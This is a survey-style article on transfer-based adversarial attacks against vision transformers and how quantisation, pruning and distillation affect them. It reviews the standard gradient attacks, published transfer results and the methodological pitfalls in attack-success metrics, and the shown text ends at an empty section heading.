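# Adversarial attacks that transfer between vision transformers, and how model compression changes them

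## Vision transformers, adversarial examples and model compression

An adversarial example is an input, here an image, that an attacker has changed within a set limit so that a model misclassifies it. The change is usually too faint for a person to notice. An adversarial image computed on one model often fools a second model, even if the attacker has never had access to the second one. Researchers call this transfer. Vision transformers (ViTs), a family of image models that dates from 2020, are vulnerable to such attacks, as older image models are. Many ViTs are too large for a phone or a camera, so engineers compress them by storing the weights in fewer bits, removing parts of the network, or training a smaller network to replace it. Compression changes the function the model computes, and researchers disagree about whether it makes transferred attacks weaker or stronger.

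### How a vision transformer classifies an image

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ViT, which applies the transformer, a network design from language processing, to images with as few changes as possible. The model cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into $N = HW/P^2$ square patches of $P \times P$ pixels. A common setting is an image of 224 × 224 pixels with patches of 16 × 16, which gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch then holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear projection turns into a vector of fixed length, called the patch's token. Attention alone does not account for the order of the tokens, so the model adds a learned position vector to each one. It also places one extra token, the class token, at the start of the sequence.

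The tokens then pass through a stack of blocks with the same layout, 12 of them in the version known as ViT-Base. The first half of each block is self-attention. Three learned matrices turn every token into a query, a key and a value, and the layer computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. The softmax turns the match between one query and all the keys into weights that add up to one, so each token's output is a weighted average of the values of all tokens. ViT-Base runs 12 of these operations, or heads, side by side in each block. The second half of the block is a small two-layer network that processes each token separately. After the last block, a classifier converts the class token's vector into a score for every class and ignores the remaining tokens.

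A convolutional neural network (CNN), the older standard design, combines neighbouring pixels first and relates distant parts of the image only in deeper layers. In a ViT, attention spans the whole image from the first block, so a change to one patch can alter every other token in that block.

Two descendants of the ViT, DeiT and Swin, appear throughout the literature on attacks. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeiT, which keeps the ViT architecture but changes the training so that the model needs only ImageNet, a standard set of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) limited attention to small windows, shifted the windows from layer to layer so that information could cross their borders, and merged neighbouring patches in the deeper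 layers.

### What an attacker computes

Most work on adversarial examples states the attack as a constrained maximisation. In the notation of Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review that covers more than a hundred transfer attacks, the attacker looks for

$$x^{adv} = \underset{\|x'-x\|_p \le \epsilon}{\arg\max}\; \mathcal{L}(f(x'), y).$$

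Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ its true label, $f$ the classifier and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss, a measure of error that training reduces and the attacker increases. $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Most studies measure it in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so no colour value may change by more than $\epsilon$; the $\ell_2$ norm instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. An untargeted attack succeeds when $f(x^{adv})$ is any class other than $y$. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong class and is much harder to transfer.

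A robustness figure means little without the attack's budget, $\epsilon$, which limits how much each pixel can change. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, attacked a ViT-Base model that classified 75.7% of unaltered images correctly (its clean accuracy). Under attack, that share (its robust accuracy) fell to 48.9% at $\epsilon = 0.001$, 14.6% at 0.003 and 0.9% at 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is between two and three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

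In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation for why such small changes matter, starting with a linear model whose score is the product $w^\top x$ of weights and inputs. Adding a perturbation $\eta$ shifts the score by $w^\top \eta$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, the score rises most when $\eta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$, which changes every input by the full budget in the direction that raises the score. With $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$. The effect grows with $n$ even though the budget for each input stays fixed, and a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work on them.

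Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), replaces the weights with the gradient of the loss with respect to the image:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x), y)\right).$$

One pass backwards through the network yields the gradient, so FGSM is cheap. It is also crude, because a deep network is only roughly linear and the best direction changes along the way. The iterative version, I-FGSM, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) credits to Kurakin and colleagues, takes $T$ smaller steps of size $\alpha$, commonly $\epsilon/T$, and computes a new gradient at each:

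$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x_t), y)\right)\right\}, \qquad x_0 = x.$$

The operator $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips the result to the permitted range around the original image. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack used for Shao and colleagues' figures above, applies the same update, and most versions start from a random point.

The momentum version, MI-FGSM, keeps a running sum of past gradients and steps along that sum:

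$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x_t), y)}{\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x_t), y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g_{t+1})\right\}.$$

The sum starts at $g_0 = 0$, and the decay factor $\mu$ sets how quickly the influence of old gradients fades. Dividing by the $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of absolute values) puts the gradients of different steps on the same scale. Directions that persist from step to step build up in $g$, while directions that keep flipping cancel out.

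All three methods compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single $\delta$ within the budget that makes the model misclassify $x + \delta$ for most images $x$, so the attacker can compute it once and add it to any image. With an adversarial patch, the attacker may change the pixels in a small region by any amount but must leave the rest of the image unchanged. A patch is plainly visible, but it can be printed as a sticker and placed in front of a camera, where an attacker cannot adjust every pixel of the scene.

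### Source, target and transfer

The attacker computes the gradient in these formulas on a source model, which many papers call the "surrogate", and uses the resulting adversarial example to try to fool a target model, or "victim". In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target, including its weights and gradients, and usually uses it as the source. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access. The attacker can instead query the target many times and adjust the image according to the scores or labels it returns, or rely on transfer, which requires no contact with the target before the attack.

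An attack that works well on its source model may transfer poorly to others. Wang and colleagues computed adversarial examples for 1,000 images on ResNet-50, a standard CNN, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255 and ten steps for the iterative methods. They then tested other models on these examples, including one that had undergone adversarial training, meaning that its training images included adversarial examples. The table gives the percentage of images that each model misclassified.

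| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 11.9 | 19.4 | 40.0 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 7.5 | 15.7 | 39.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 14.5 | 28.1 | 40.6 |

I-FGSM almost always fools its source model, ResNet-50, but does worse than the single-step method on both transformers. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the repeated steps exploit peculiarities of ResNet-50 that other models lack. Momentum offsets part of the problem. OPS, a recent attack in the same benchmark that applies many random transformations and perturbations while it computes the gradient, reached 90.6% on the same ViT, so the low figures for these basic methods do not show that ViTs are safe from attacks made on CNNs.

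Transfer between two models also depends on which one the attack is computed on. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks on handwritten digits, one of them adversarially. FGSM examples computed on the adversarially trained network gave the plain one an error rate of 40.9%, while examples computed on the plain network gave the adversarially trained one an error rate of 19.6%. A transfer result therefore has to state which model was the source and which was the target. Attacks from a full model (the original, uncompressed network) to its compressed copy are a separate experiment from attacks in the other direction, and the results can differ.

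### Four ways to compress a model

ViT-Huge, the largest model that Dosovitskiy and colleagues built, has 632 million weights. At 32 bits each, they take up about 2.5 gigabytes, not counting working memory. In *Vision Transformers on the Edge*, a survey of ViT compression, Saha and Xu (2025) judge models of this size impractical for edge devices, such as phones, cameras and vehicle computers, without optimisation. Compression can reduce a model's memory use, the amount of arithmetic it does or its running time, but a method that reduces one of these may not reduce another.

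Quantisation rounds each weight, and often each activation (an intermediate value that the network computes for an image), to one of a small number of levels, so that it can be stored in fewer bits. ViT-Base has 86 million weights, which take up about 344 megabytes at 32 bits and 86 megabytes at 8 bits. Quantisation always saves memory, but whether it saves time depends on the chip. The model runs faster if the activations are also in low precision and the hardware has fast integer arithmetic. If the chip converts 8-bit weights back to floating point before each multiplication, the model does as much arithmetic as before.

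Weight pruning sets weights, neurons or attention heads to zero or removes them. The simplest rule, magnitude pruning, deletes a chosen percentage of weights, starting with those closest to zero. Unstructured pruning deletes weights scattered through the matrices. The model then needs less storage in a suitable format, but Saha and Xu warn that it often runs no faster, because the gaps do not match how hardware fetches and multiplies numbers. Structured pruning removes whole heads, channels or layers and leaves smaller, dense matrices that run well on ordinary chips, though it often loses more accuracy. UVC, one of the methods in the survey, prunes heads and dimensions inside the layers and halved the arithmetic of DeiT-Tiny without much loss of accuracy. Some methods delete entire transformer blocks.

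Token pruning reduces computation by giving later blocks fewer tokens to process, but it keeps every weight. *Compact Vision Transformer by Reduction of Kernel Complexity* (2025) lists methods that discard, merge or filter the less informative tokens. Liu and colleagues estimate that one attention layer takes $4NC^2 + 2N^2C$ operations for $N$ tokens of length $C$. For ViT-Base, with 196 patch tokens of length 768, this is about 521 million operations, and halving the number of tokens reduces it to about 246 million. The model file stays the same size because the tokens kept vary from image to image, and processing any image may require any of the weights.

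Distillation trains one network, the student, to match the outputs or internal features of another, the teacher. It saves memory and computation only if the student is smaller. Touvron and colleagues' smallest model, DeiT-Ti, has 5 million weights and processed 2,536 images a second on their graphics card, while DeiT-B has 86 million and processed 292. Distillation raised DeiT-Ti's accuracy on ImageNet from 72.2% to 74.3%. A distilled model is not necessarily a compressed one, however. Touvron and colleagues' default teacher was a CNN with 84 million weights, so the distilled DeiT-B is slightly larger than the network it learned from. An experiment on a distilled DeiT-B therefore shows the effect of learning from a CNN but provides little evidence about the effect of shrinking a model.

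### How to measure transfer, and how the measure misleads

The usual measure is the attack success rate. Wang and colleagues define it over a set $\mathcal{A}$ of adversarial examples as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{x_i^{adv}\in\mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i\right],$$

that is, the share of adversarial examples that the target $f$ misclassifies. The formula does not ask whether the target classified the image correctly before the attack. Unless the experimenter has removed such images beforehand, every mistake that the model would have made anyway counts as a success for the attacker.

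If a hypothetical compressed model classifies 760 of 1,000 clean images correctly and misclassifies 700 under attack, the attack's raw success rate is 70%. But the model had already misclassified 240 of the images before the attack. If all 240 stay misclassified, the attack flipped 700 − 240 = 460 of the 760 images that the model originally classified correctly, or 60.5%.

Suppose the full model classifies 850 of the same images correctly and the attack flips the same 60.5% of those, about 514. Adding the model's 150 clean errors gives 664 misclassified images, a raw rate of 66.4%. The compressed model looks 3.6 points more vulnerable, although the attack works equally well on both. Compression commonly lowers clean accuracy, so comparing raw rates is biased towards finding that compression weakens a model.

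Published figures show signs of the same effect. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the adversarially trained model's error rate is almost the same under FGSM (40.0%), I-FGSM (39.7%) and MI-FGSM (40.6%), while ViT's nearly doubles from the weakest of these attacks to the strongest. The most likely reason is that the adversarially trained model gets close to 40% of the images wrong without any attack, which would mean the three attacks had almost no effect on it. Shao and colleagues also report transfer as a plain error rate. Their models' clean accuracy ranges from 69.4% to 84.0%, so a target's error rate before any attack can be anywhere from 16% to about 31%.

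The remedy is to change the denominator. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) counts only images that the target classified correctly before the attack, precisely so that detectors of different accuracy can be compared:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{cond}} = \frac{\left|\{i : f(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } f(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i\}\right|}{\left|\{i : f(x_i) = y_i\}\right|}.$$

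Calculating this rate requires the model's result on each image, both clean and attacked. The two totals in the invented example are not enough, because an attack sometimes corrects a wrong answer. If it corrected 20 of the 240 clean errors, it must have made 480 correct answers wrong rather than 460, and the conditional rate would be 63.2%.

Some papers instead count only the adversarial examples that fool the source model. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) reports how often these examples also fool the target, which separates poor transfer from an attack that failed on the source. The count can still include images that the target misclassifies without any attack. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) likewise defines transferability as a conditional probability, because a joint probability would vary with the accuracy of both models and the strength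 of the attack on the source. "Transfer rate" can thus mean several things, and two papers may report different numbers for the same experiment.

Even the conditional rate does not compare a full model and its compressed copy quite fairly, because it is calculated over different images for each model (850 and 760 in the invented case). The images that the copy no longer classifies correctly are probably borderline ones, whose classification an attack would have changed easily. They count only towards the full model's rate, so the copy may look more robust than it is. The cleanest comparison uses only the images that both models classify correctly without an attack, and reports each model's clean accuracy alongside.

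## Three views of what compression does to adversarial attacks

Researchers who have attacked compressed models draw three conclusions. Some hold that a compressed model has the same weaknesses as the full model because it computes almost the same function, so an attack made on either one works on the other. Others hold that compression protects a model because it caps or removes some of the internal signals that an attack exploits. A third group holds that compression makes a model more fragile because it leaves the network very sensitive in a few directions. Most of the evidence comes from small CNNs, and much of it concerns white-box attacks rather than transfer.

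### Inheritance: compression barely moves the decision boundary

A model's decision boundary is the set of images where its answer changes from one class to another. Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019), in *To Compress or Not to Compress*, argue that pruning largely preserves the features a CNN has learned. The boundary therefore stays roughly where it was, and the same altered images still cross it. They compare the danger to Heartbleed, a software flaw that forced repairs to many unrelated systems, because one adversarial example might fool every product derived from the same uncompressed model.

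Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a formula that makes the argument more exact. Let $g$ be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the image, and $\hat g$ the gradient of the source's loss. An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of $\epsilon$ takes a step of that length along the source gradient, $\delta = \epsilon\,\hat g/\|\hat g\|_2$. To first order, the target's loss rises by

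$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx \delta^\top g = \epsilon\,\frac{\hat g^\top g}{\|\hat g\|_2} = \epsilon\,\|g\|_2\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker steps along $g$ itself and gains $\epsilon\|g\|_2$, the most that the budget allows. A transferred attack keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of that gain, so a cosine of 0.9 keeps 90% and a cosine of 0.2 keeps 20%. Even 0.2 is far above chance. For colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.003.

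The same geometry shows roughly how much compression would have to distort a gradient to stop an attack. Suppose the compressed model's gradient equals the full model's gradient plus an error at right angles to it, and the error is $r$ times as long as the full model's gradient. The cosine between the two gradients is then $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$, which falls to 0.9 when $r$ is 0.48 and to 0.2 when $r$ is 4.9. An error half as long as the full model's gradient therefore reduces the attacker's gain by only about a tenth.

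With an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the step is $\epsilon\,\text{sign}(\hat g)$ and the share of the white-box gain that survives is

$$\frac{\sum_i \text{sign}(\hat g_i)\,g_i}{\sum_i |g_i|}.$$

Only the signs of the source gradient affect the result. The formula weights each input value by the size of the target's gradient there, then subtracts the share of the weight where the signs disagree from the share where they agree. Keeping 90% of the gain therefore requires the signs to agree on 95% of the weight. Compression most easily flips signs where the gradient is close to zero, and those input values have little weight.

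However, a transferred attack succeeds only if it raises the loss enough to change the predicted class. Suppose an image changes class once the target's loss has risen by 1. If a white-box attack would raise the loss by 10, a transferred attack with a cosine of 0.2 raises it by 2 and succeeds. If the white-box attack would raise it by only 1.05, a transferred attack with a cosine of 0.9 raises it by 0.945 and fails. A large budget can therefore hide real differences between two models, and a very small one can exaggerate them. The formula is also a linear approximation. Demontis and colleagues expect it to hold for small perturbations or for functions with little curvature, and a ten-step attack on a deep network may meet neither condition.

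The cosine is the same whichever model is the source. So, to first order, an attack can transfer better from the full model to its copy than from the copy to the full model only if the copy has the larger gradient or the image is closer to the copy's decision boundary.

Demontis and colleagues tested their account on classifiers that separate handwritten eights from nines and on detectors of Android malware. They trained the source and target on different samples of the data, and built heavily and lightly regularised versions of each type of classifier. Regularisation is a constraint in training that favours simpler functions. The better the source and target gradients aligned, the closer the error rate under a transferred attack came to that under a white-box attack. Heavily regularised targets had smaller gradients and were harder to fool. Heavily regularised sources produced attacks that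 transferred better, because the sources' loss varied less from one training set to the next.

A compressed copy starts from the full model's weights and is usually trained on the same data, so its gradients should align with the full model's more closely than a separately trained model's would. This is an inference, because the models in these tests differed in regularisation, not compression.

### Attacks in three directions between full and compressed models

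Zhao and colleagues tested the inheritance view directly on two small CNNs. LeNet5 has 431,000 weights and correctly classified 99.36% of images on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. CifarNet has 1.3 million weights and correctly classified 85.93% on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. They used magnitude pruning, but let a deleted weight return if it grew again during retraining. They report each pruned network's density, the share of its weights that are not zero. In separate experiments, they quantised weights and activations to fixed-point numbers of various widths. After compression, they retrained every LeNet5 for 350 passes through the training data and every CifarNet for 300.

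Zhao and colleagues used I-FGSM, DeepFool, and I-FGM, a variant of I-FGSM that steps along the gradient itself instead of its sign. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the classifier as linear and moves the image just across the nearest boundary, which usually takes a smaller change than I-FGSM makes. They chose attacks that transfer poorly so that the results would give a lower bound on transfer. For comparison, they trained two LeNet5 networks and two CifarNets from different random starting weights. DeepFool examples transferred 7% of the time between the LeNet5 networks and 60% of the time between the CifarNets.

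Zhao and colleagues don't make clear how much they allowed I-FGSM to change an image. They took 12 steps of 0.02. The notation of their algorithm suggests a limit of 0.02 around the original image, but their text describes a limit around the image from the previous step, which would allow a total change of up to 0.24.

Each attack ran in three directions, which correspond to attackers with different access:

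| Direction | Attacker's position | Pruned models | Quantised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed model to itself | Buys a device and extracts its model | Attacks generally keep working | Stable above 8 bits, somewhat weaker at 4 bits |
| Full model to compressed model | Downloads a public model that a firm has compressed for its product | Slightly weaker at moderate sparsity | Stable above 8 bits, somewhat weaker at 4 bits |
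| Compressed model to full model | Buys a device and attacks the firm's hidden full model | Effective after light pruning, ineffective at very low density | Somewhat weaker when the numbers have few integer bits |

Light pruning did not stop attacks in any direction. I-FGSM examples made on lightly pruned networks worked very well on the full model. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because pruning deletes weights that matter little, so the remaining gradients follow the most prominent features, which the full model shares. They measure accuracy under attack without correcting for images that the compressed model gets wrong even without an attack. At very low densities, where clean accuracy collapses, the curves for attacks on pruned models therefore combine the damage from the attack and from pruning.

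Zhao and colleagues contradict themselves on whether adversarial examples from heavily pruned models work against the full model, which they call the baseline. They write in the introduction that examples from extremely sparse models are "no longer effective on the baseline model", but in the conclusion that attacks from heavily pruned models "work effectively" against it. The abstracts also differ. In the version that the University of Cambridge's repository holds under *To compress or not to compress*, such examples "remain effective" on uncompressed models, while in the conference paper examples at high sparsity are "marginally less transferable".

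The results section by Zhao and colleagues is the best guide because it describes the measured curves. For all three attacks, examples made on networks with very few remaining weights failed on the full model. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the sparse networks' feature space, which had become very different from the original. They add that such networks often lose too much accuracy for practical use, so the exception does little to weaken the inheritance view for models that someone would deploy.

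### Protection: clipped activations and simpler functions

The main mechanism behind the protection view comes from the quantisation results in the same paper. A fixed-point number has integer bits, which set the largest value it can hold, and fraction bits, which set the step size. Zhao and colleagues gave their 4-bit models one integer bit, their 8-bit models two, and all wider models four. Removing an integer bit roughly halves the largest value, and the model clips anything above that value.

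Many attacks work by driving one activation far above the others in its layer until the model's answer changes. If the model clips activations at a low ceiling, the attacker has to find a subtler combination of activations. Clipping the weights mainly hinders transfer from the quantised model to the original. It sets several large weights to the same maximum, so an attacker who sees only the quantised model cannot tell which of them is largest in the original.

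Above 8 bits, where only the length of the fraction varied, attacks worked equally well at every width. At 4 bits, accuracy under attack rose in all three directions, except for LeNet5 under I-FGM. Zhao and colleagues call the protection marginal. DeepFool lost the most effectiveness, which they attribute to its changes often being too small to push a value to the next quantisation level. An attack that makes larger changes may not have this weakness.

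Zhao and colleagues attribute the protection to the lost integer bits, but the experiment does not isolate them. Going from 8 bits to 4 removes one integer bit and three fraction bits together, and they observe that the coarser fraction turns many small weights into zeros, much as pruning does. They hypothesize that clipping activations affects transfer. Clipping also makes the result harder to interpret, because a clipped activation does not respond to small changes in the image and so contributes nothing to the gradient. The model may be harder to fool, or adversarial examples may still exist but the attacker has lost a useful gradient for finding them, which is known as gradient masking.

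The argument for pruning rests on regularisation. Zhao and colleagues look for the density at which a network stops overfitting but has not yet lost clean accuracy. Near that density, attacks from the full model were slightly less effective on the pruned copy than at other densities. This fits Demontis and colleagues' finding that regularised classifiers have smaller gradients, although they regularised through training settings rather than by deleting weights. The earlier *Security Analysis and Enhancement of Model Compressed Deep Learning Systems* (2018) also found that attack success on HashNets, a type of compressed network, fell at every perturbation budget as the compression rate rose, while clean accuracy dropped only slightly.

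Matachana, Co and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models*, turned to universal perturbations. They trained ResNet-18, a CNN, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of small photographs of digits, and compressed it in three ways:

- Post-training pruning removed the 30% least active units from one block of the finished network, which they then fine-tuned.
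- Soft filter pruning set the weakest 10% of filters in each layer to zero during training, let them grow back over the next pass through the data, and repeated the cycle until training ended.
- Quantisation reduced the weights and activations of the hidden layers to 2, 3 or 4 bits.

In the transfer tests, the perturbation could change each colour value by up to 10 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

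On CIFAR-10, white-box universal perturbations made the quantised models misclassify about 54% to 63% of images, fewer than the full model did. But perturbations computed on the full model, or on a model pruned after training, made them misclassify 67% or more. To first order, no transferred attack can beat a white-box attack with the same budget, so the white-box attacker was probably working from misleading gradients. Matachana and colleagues also attribute the apparent robustness to gradient masking. On SVHN, quantisation gave no clear advantage even against white-box attacks.

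The two kinds of pruning gave different results. Perturbations made on the models pruned after training harmed the full model as much as a white-box attack did, as expected on the inheritance view. Perturbations made on the model with soft filter pruning did only about half as much harm, and on CIFAR-10 this model was also noticeably more resistant to perturbations from all the others. Matachana and colleagues count every misclassified image as a successful attack, and this model's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 79.5%, against 94.0% for the full model, so correcting for clean errors would increase its advantage.

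Matachana and colleagues attribute the difference to the features each network learns, which they say change with pruning during training but mostly survive pruning afterwards. A simpler explanation could be that a network pruned throughout training comes from a separate training run, whereas one pruned afterwards is a pruned copy of the original. Zhao and colleagues' DeepFool figures show that two uncompressed networks from separate runs may share few adversarial examples. Matachana and colleagues did not include a second full network as a control, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of pruning from the effect of training again.

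The effect on targeted attacks also depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, soft filter pruning lowered the success of targeted universal perturbations for seven of the ten classes, but on SVHN it left the model slightly less robust. Matachana and colleagues judge that compressed models are, overall, about as robust as their originals. They see the practical benefit as being that a firm can ship differently compressed versions of a model, which makes it harder for one universal perturbation to defeat them all.

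### Added fragility: a few very sensitive directions

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, argue that compression and robustness conflict. They study networks that are easy to compress because a few neurons, or a few directions in each weight matrix, account for most of the total magnitude of the weights. An engineer can delete the rest with little loss of accuracy. But a perturbation aligned with a dominant direction grows more as it passes through the network than it would if the same total magnitude were spread evenly, and attacks reliably find these directions. They support this claim with a mathematical bound and experiments that include transformers.

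Their claim is narrower than the name of this view suggests. It covers the pruning of whole neurons and low-rank approximation, which replaces a weight matrix with a simpler one built from a few directions. They leave quantisation to future work. They argue that compressibility, which a network can have before anyone removes a weight, makes it vulnerable, and they expect the compressed model to inherit that vulnerability. Their argument is therefore compatible with attacks carrying over from a full model to its compressed copy. They disagree with the inheritance view about whether making a model compressible leaves both versions easier to fool.

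### Mixed evidence from convolutional networks

Earlier experiments on CNNs did not show which of these views is right. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner, 2023) reviews those experiments, listing six studies of quantisation and eight of pruning. The lists include neither Zhao and colleagues' paper nor Matachana and colleagues', so the review's evidence is largely separate from theirs. None of the listed studies tested a vision transformer.

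For quantisation without adversarial training, Pavlitska and colleagues found one study that reported harm and another that reported a benefit. In the first, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) saw conventional quantisation of activations reduce robustness. They then designed a form of quantisation that limits how much each layer can amplify a change in its input, and models quantised this way were more robust than the full-precision ones. Several studies that combined quantisation with adversarial training also reported gains, but these may be due more to the training than to the lower precision. Gorsline and colleagues found that quantising the weights made no difference once the attack exceeded a critical strength, as one would expect if a strong attack is amplified more than it needs to be to succeed.

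The pruning studies disagree in a similar way. In an unpublished 2018 paper, Wang, Ding and colleagues found that pruned networks were less robust than their originals under FGSM, and that neither version withstood PGD. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) found that pruning improved robustness up to a certain sparsity, and Jordao and Pedrini (2021) also found an improvement. Pavlitska and colleagues note that these two favourable studies contain many more experiments, but that both retrained their networks after pruning and neither reported results for PGD. The improvements were found under weaker attacks and may not hold under PGD.

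Few of the studies address transfer directly. Ye and colleagues (2019) found that a pruned network withstood transferred attacks better than the dense one, but they had adversarially trained the pruned network while pruning it.

Two patterns recur across the review: most networks were more robust after retraining that followed pruning, and beyond a critical compression ratio, robustness fell before clean accuracy. An engineer who checks only clean accuracy can therefore approve a model that has already become easier to attack. *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness* (2019) cites an experiment in which moderate sparsity improved robustness, but networks with fewer than 5% of their weights left could become more fragile. If this pattern is general, studies that stop at different compression levels can correctly report opposite effects.

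### Where the three views part

The disagreement comes down to these points:

- Holders of the inheritance view expect compression to leave both the size and the direction of the gradient nearly unchanged. Arguments for protection need a smaller gradient or a different direction, and the argument for fragility implies greater sensitivity along a few directions. Zhao and colleagues and Matachana and colleagues measured accuracy and error rates, which mix the two quantities. Measuring gradient norms and cosines on the same images would separate them, provided the compressed model's gradients are usable.

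- A failed white-box attack counts as robustness for some supporters of the protection view. A supporter of inheritance will first want to see an attack from the full model fail as well. The CIFAR-10 results for quantisation did not pass that test.

- The inheritance argument applies most clearly to a copy that keeps the original's weights. It has less force for a network that engineers prune throughout training, and it is not obvious how much retraining turns a copy into a new network.

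- Moderate compression may regularise a model and severe compression may damage it. The practical dispute is over where the change happens, and whether it happens before clean accuracy gives a warning.

- The result also depends on the comparison. Pavlitska and colleagues report that pruned networks were often much more robust than small networks of the same size, while against their own full models they were at best similar in many cases. A firm that must fit a model into a fixed amount of memory needs the first comparison. The second one matters to a firm deciding whether to compress at all.

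## How well attacks made on one vision transformer fool other models

Transfer rates between uncompressed models are the baseline for judging how compression affects transfer. In the first large comparison on ImageNet, from 2021, adversarial examples made on one ViT with basic attacks fooled a closely related model about 90% of the time, but fooled CNNs less than half the time. Researchers have since built attacks that transfer much better, so an early low rate may reflect a weak attack rather than a robust target.

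### Related and unrelated models

Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, tested pairs of ViTs, ordinary ResNets and BiT models, which are CNNs pretrained on a much larger image collection. For each pair, they took 1,000 images that both models classified correctly, attacked the source model with FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM, and reported the highest of the three success rates against the target. The $\ell_\infty$ budget was 0.062 (about 16/255) on ImageNet and half that on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet examples that fooled each target.

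| Source | ViT-B | ViT-L | BiT-50 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | – | 89.1 | 40.8 | 44.0 | 40.1 |
| ViT-L | 90.9 | – | 40.0 | 43.7 | 40.8 |
| BiT-50 | 9.8 | 8.4 | – | 24.7 | 18.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 55.3 | – | 86.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 25.9 | 22.1 | 54.1 | 89.4 | – |

ViT-B has 12 blocks and ViT-L has 24, yet attacks on either one usually fool the other. Attacks transfer about as well between the two ResNets. BiT-50 is also a CNN, but its adversarial examples fool the ResNets only 19% to 25% of the time, and attacks between two BiT models of different sizes succeeded at similar rates. So attacks do not always transfer well within the same broad family of models.

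On the two CIFAR datasets, Mahmood and colleagues also trained a second copy of each model and tested whether attacks made on one copy fooled the other. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was between 89.6% and 99.6% for the four ViTs and about 86% for the two ResNets. The ViT copies may have started from the same pretrained weights, which would make them more alike than networks trained from scratch. Even so, if 95% of attacks on a full ViT also fool its compressed copy, that rate may be no higher than it would be against a retrained ViT of the original size. Matachana and colleagues' study of compressed CNNs did not include a retrained copy as a control.

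Transfer between ViTs can drop when they process images differently. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples from a ViT-B with 16 × 16 patches fooled a ViT-B with 32 × 32 patches 57.1% of the time, and the reverse rate was 84.1%. On ImageNet, examples from a ViT-L that takes 224 × 224 pixel images fooled a ViT-L that takes 512 × 512 pixel images 64.5% of the time, and the reverse rate was 43.4%. An attacker has to resize the image between these two models, which probably damages the perturbation. If an engineer lowers a model's input resolution while quantising it, the resolution change alone could therefore reduce transfer.

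Transfer depends on training as well as architecture. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) used 5,000 ImageNet images that all seven of their source models classified correctly, again with a budget of 16/255. They reported what share of the adversarial examples that fooled the source also fooled the target. The table shows their results for attacks made on ViT-B. DI (diverse inputs) randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient, so that the perturbation cannot rely on exact pixel positions.

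| Target | PGD | MI-FGSM | DI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 57.6 | 62.7 | 87.8 |
| ViT-L | 36.4 | 49.6 | 78.6 |
| DeiT-B | 29.5 | 38.4 | 63.8 |
| Swin-B | 14.0 | 18.7 | 53.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 10.2 | 21.6 | 36.7 |

All three attacks transfer better to ViT-S and ViT-L, which differ from ViT-B in size, than to DeiT-B, which has the same architecture as ViT-B but a different training procedure. Swin-B is also a transformer, but under MI-FGSM it is slightly harder to fool than ResNet-50. A compressed copy made from the original's weights shares its architecture and training, so one would expect attacks to transfer to it at least as well as to ViT-S. If they do not, compression has changed something that affects transfer.

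### Why attacks transfer better from transformers to CNNs

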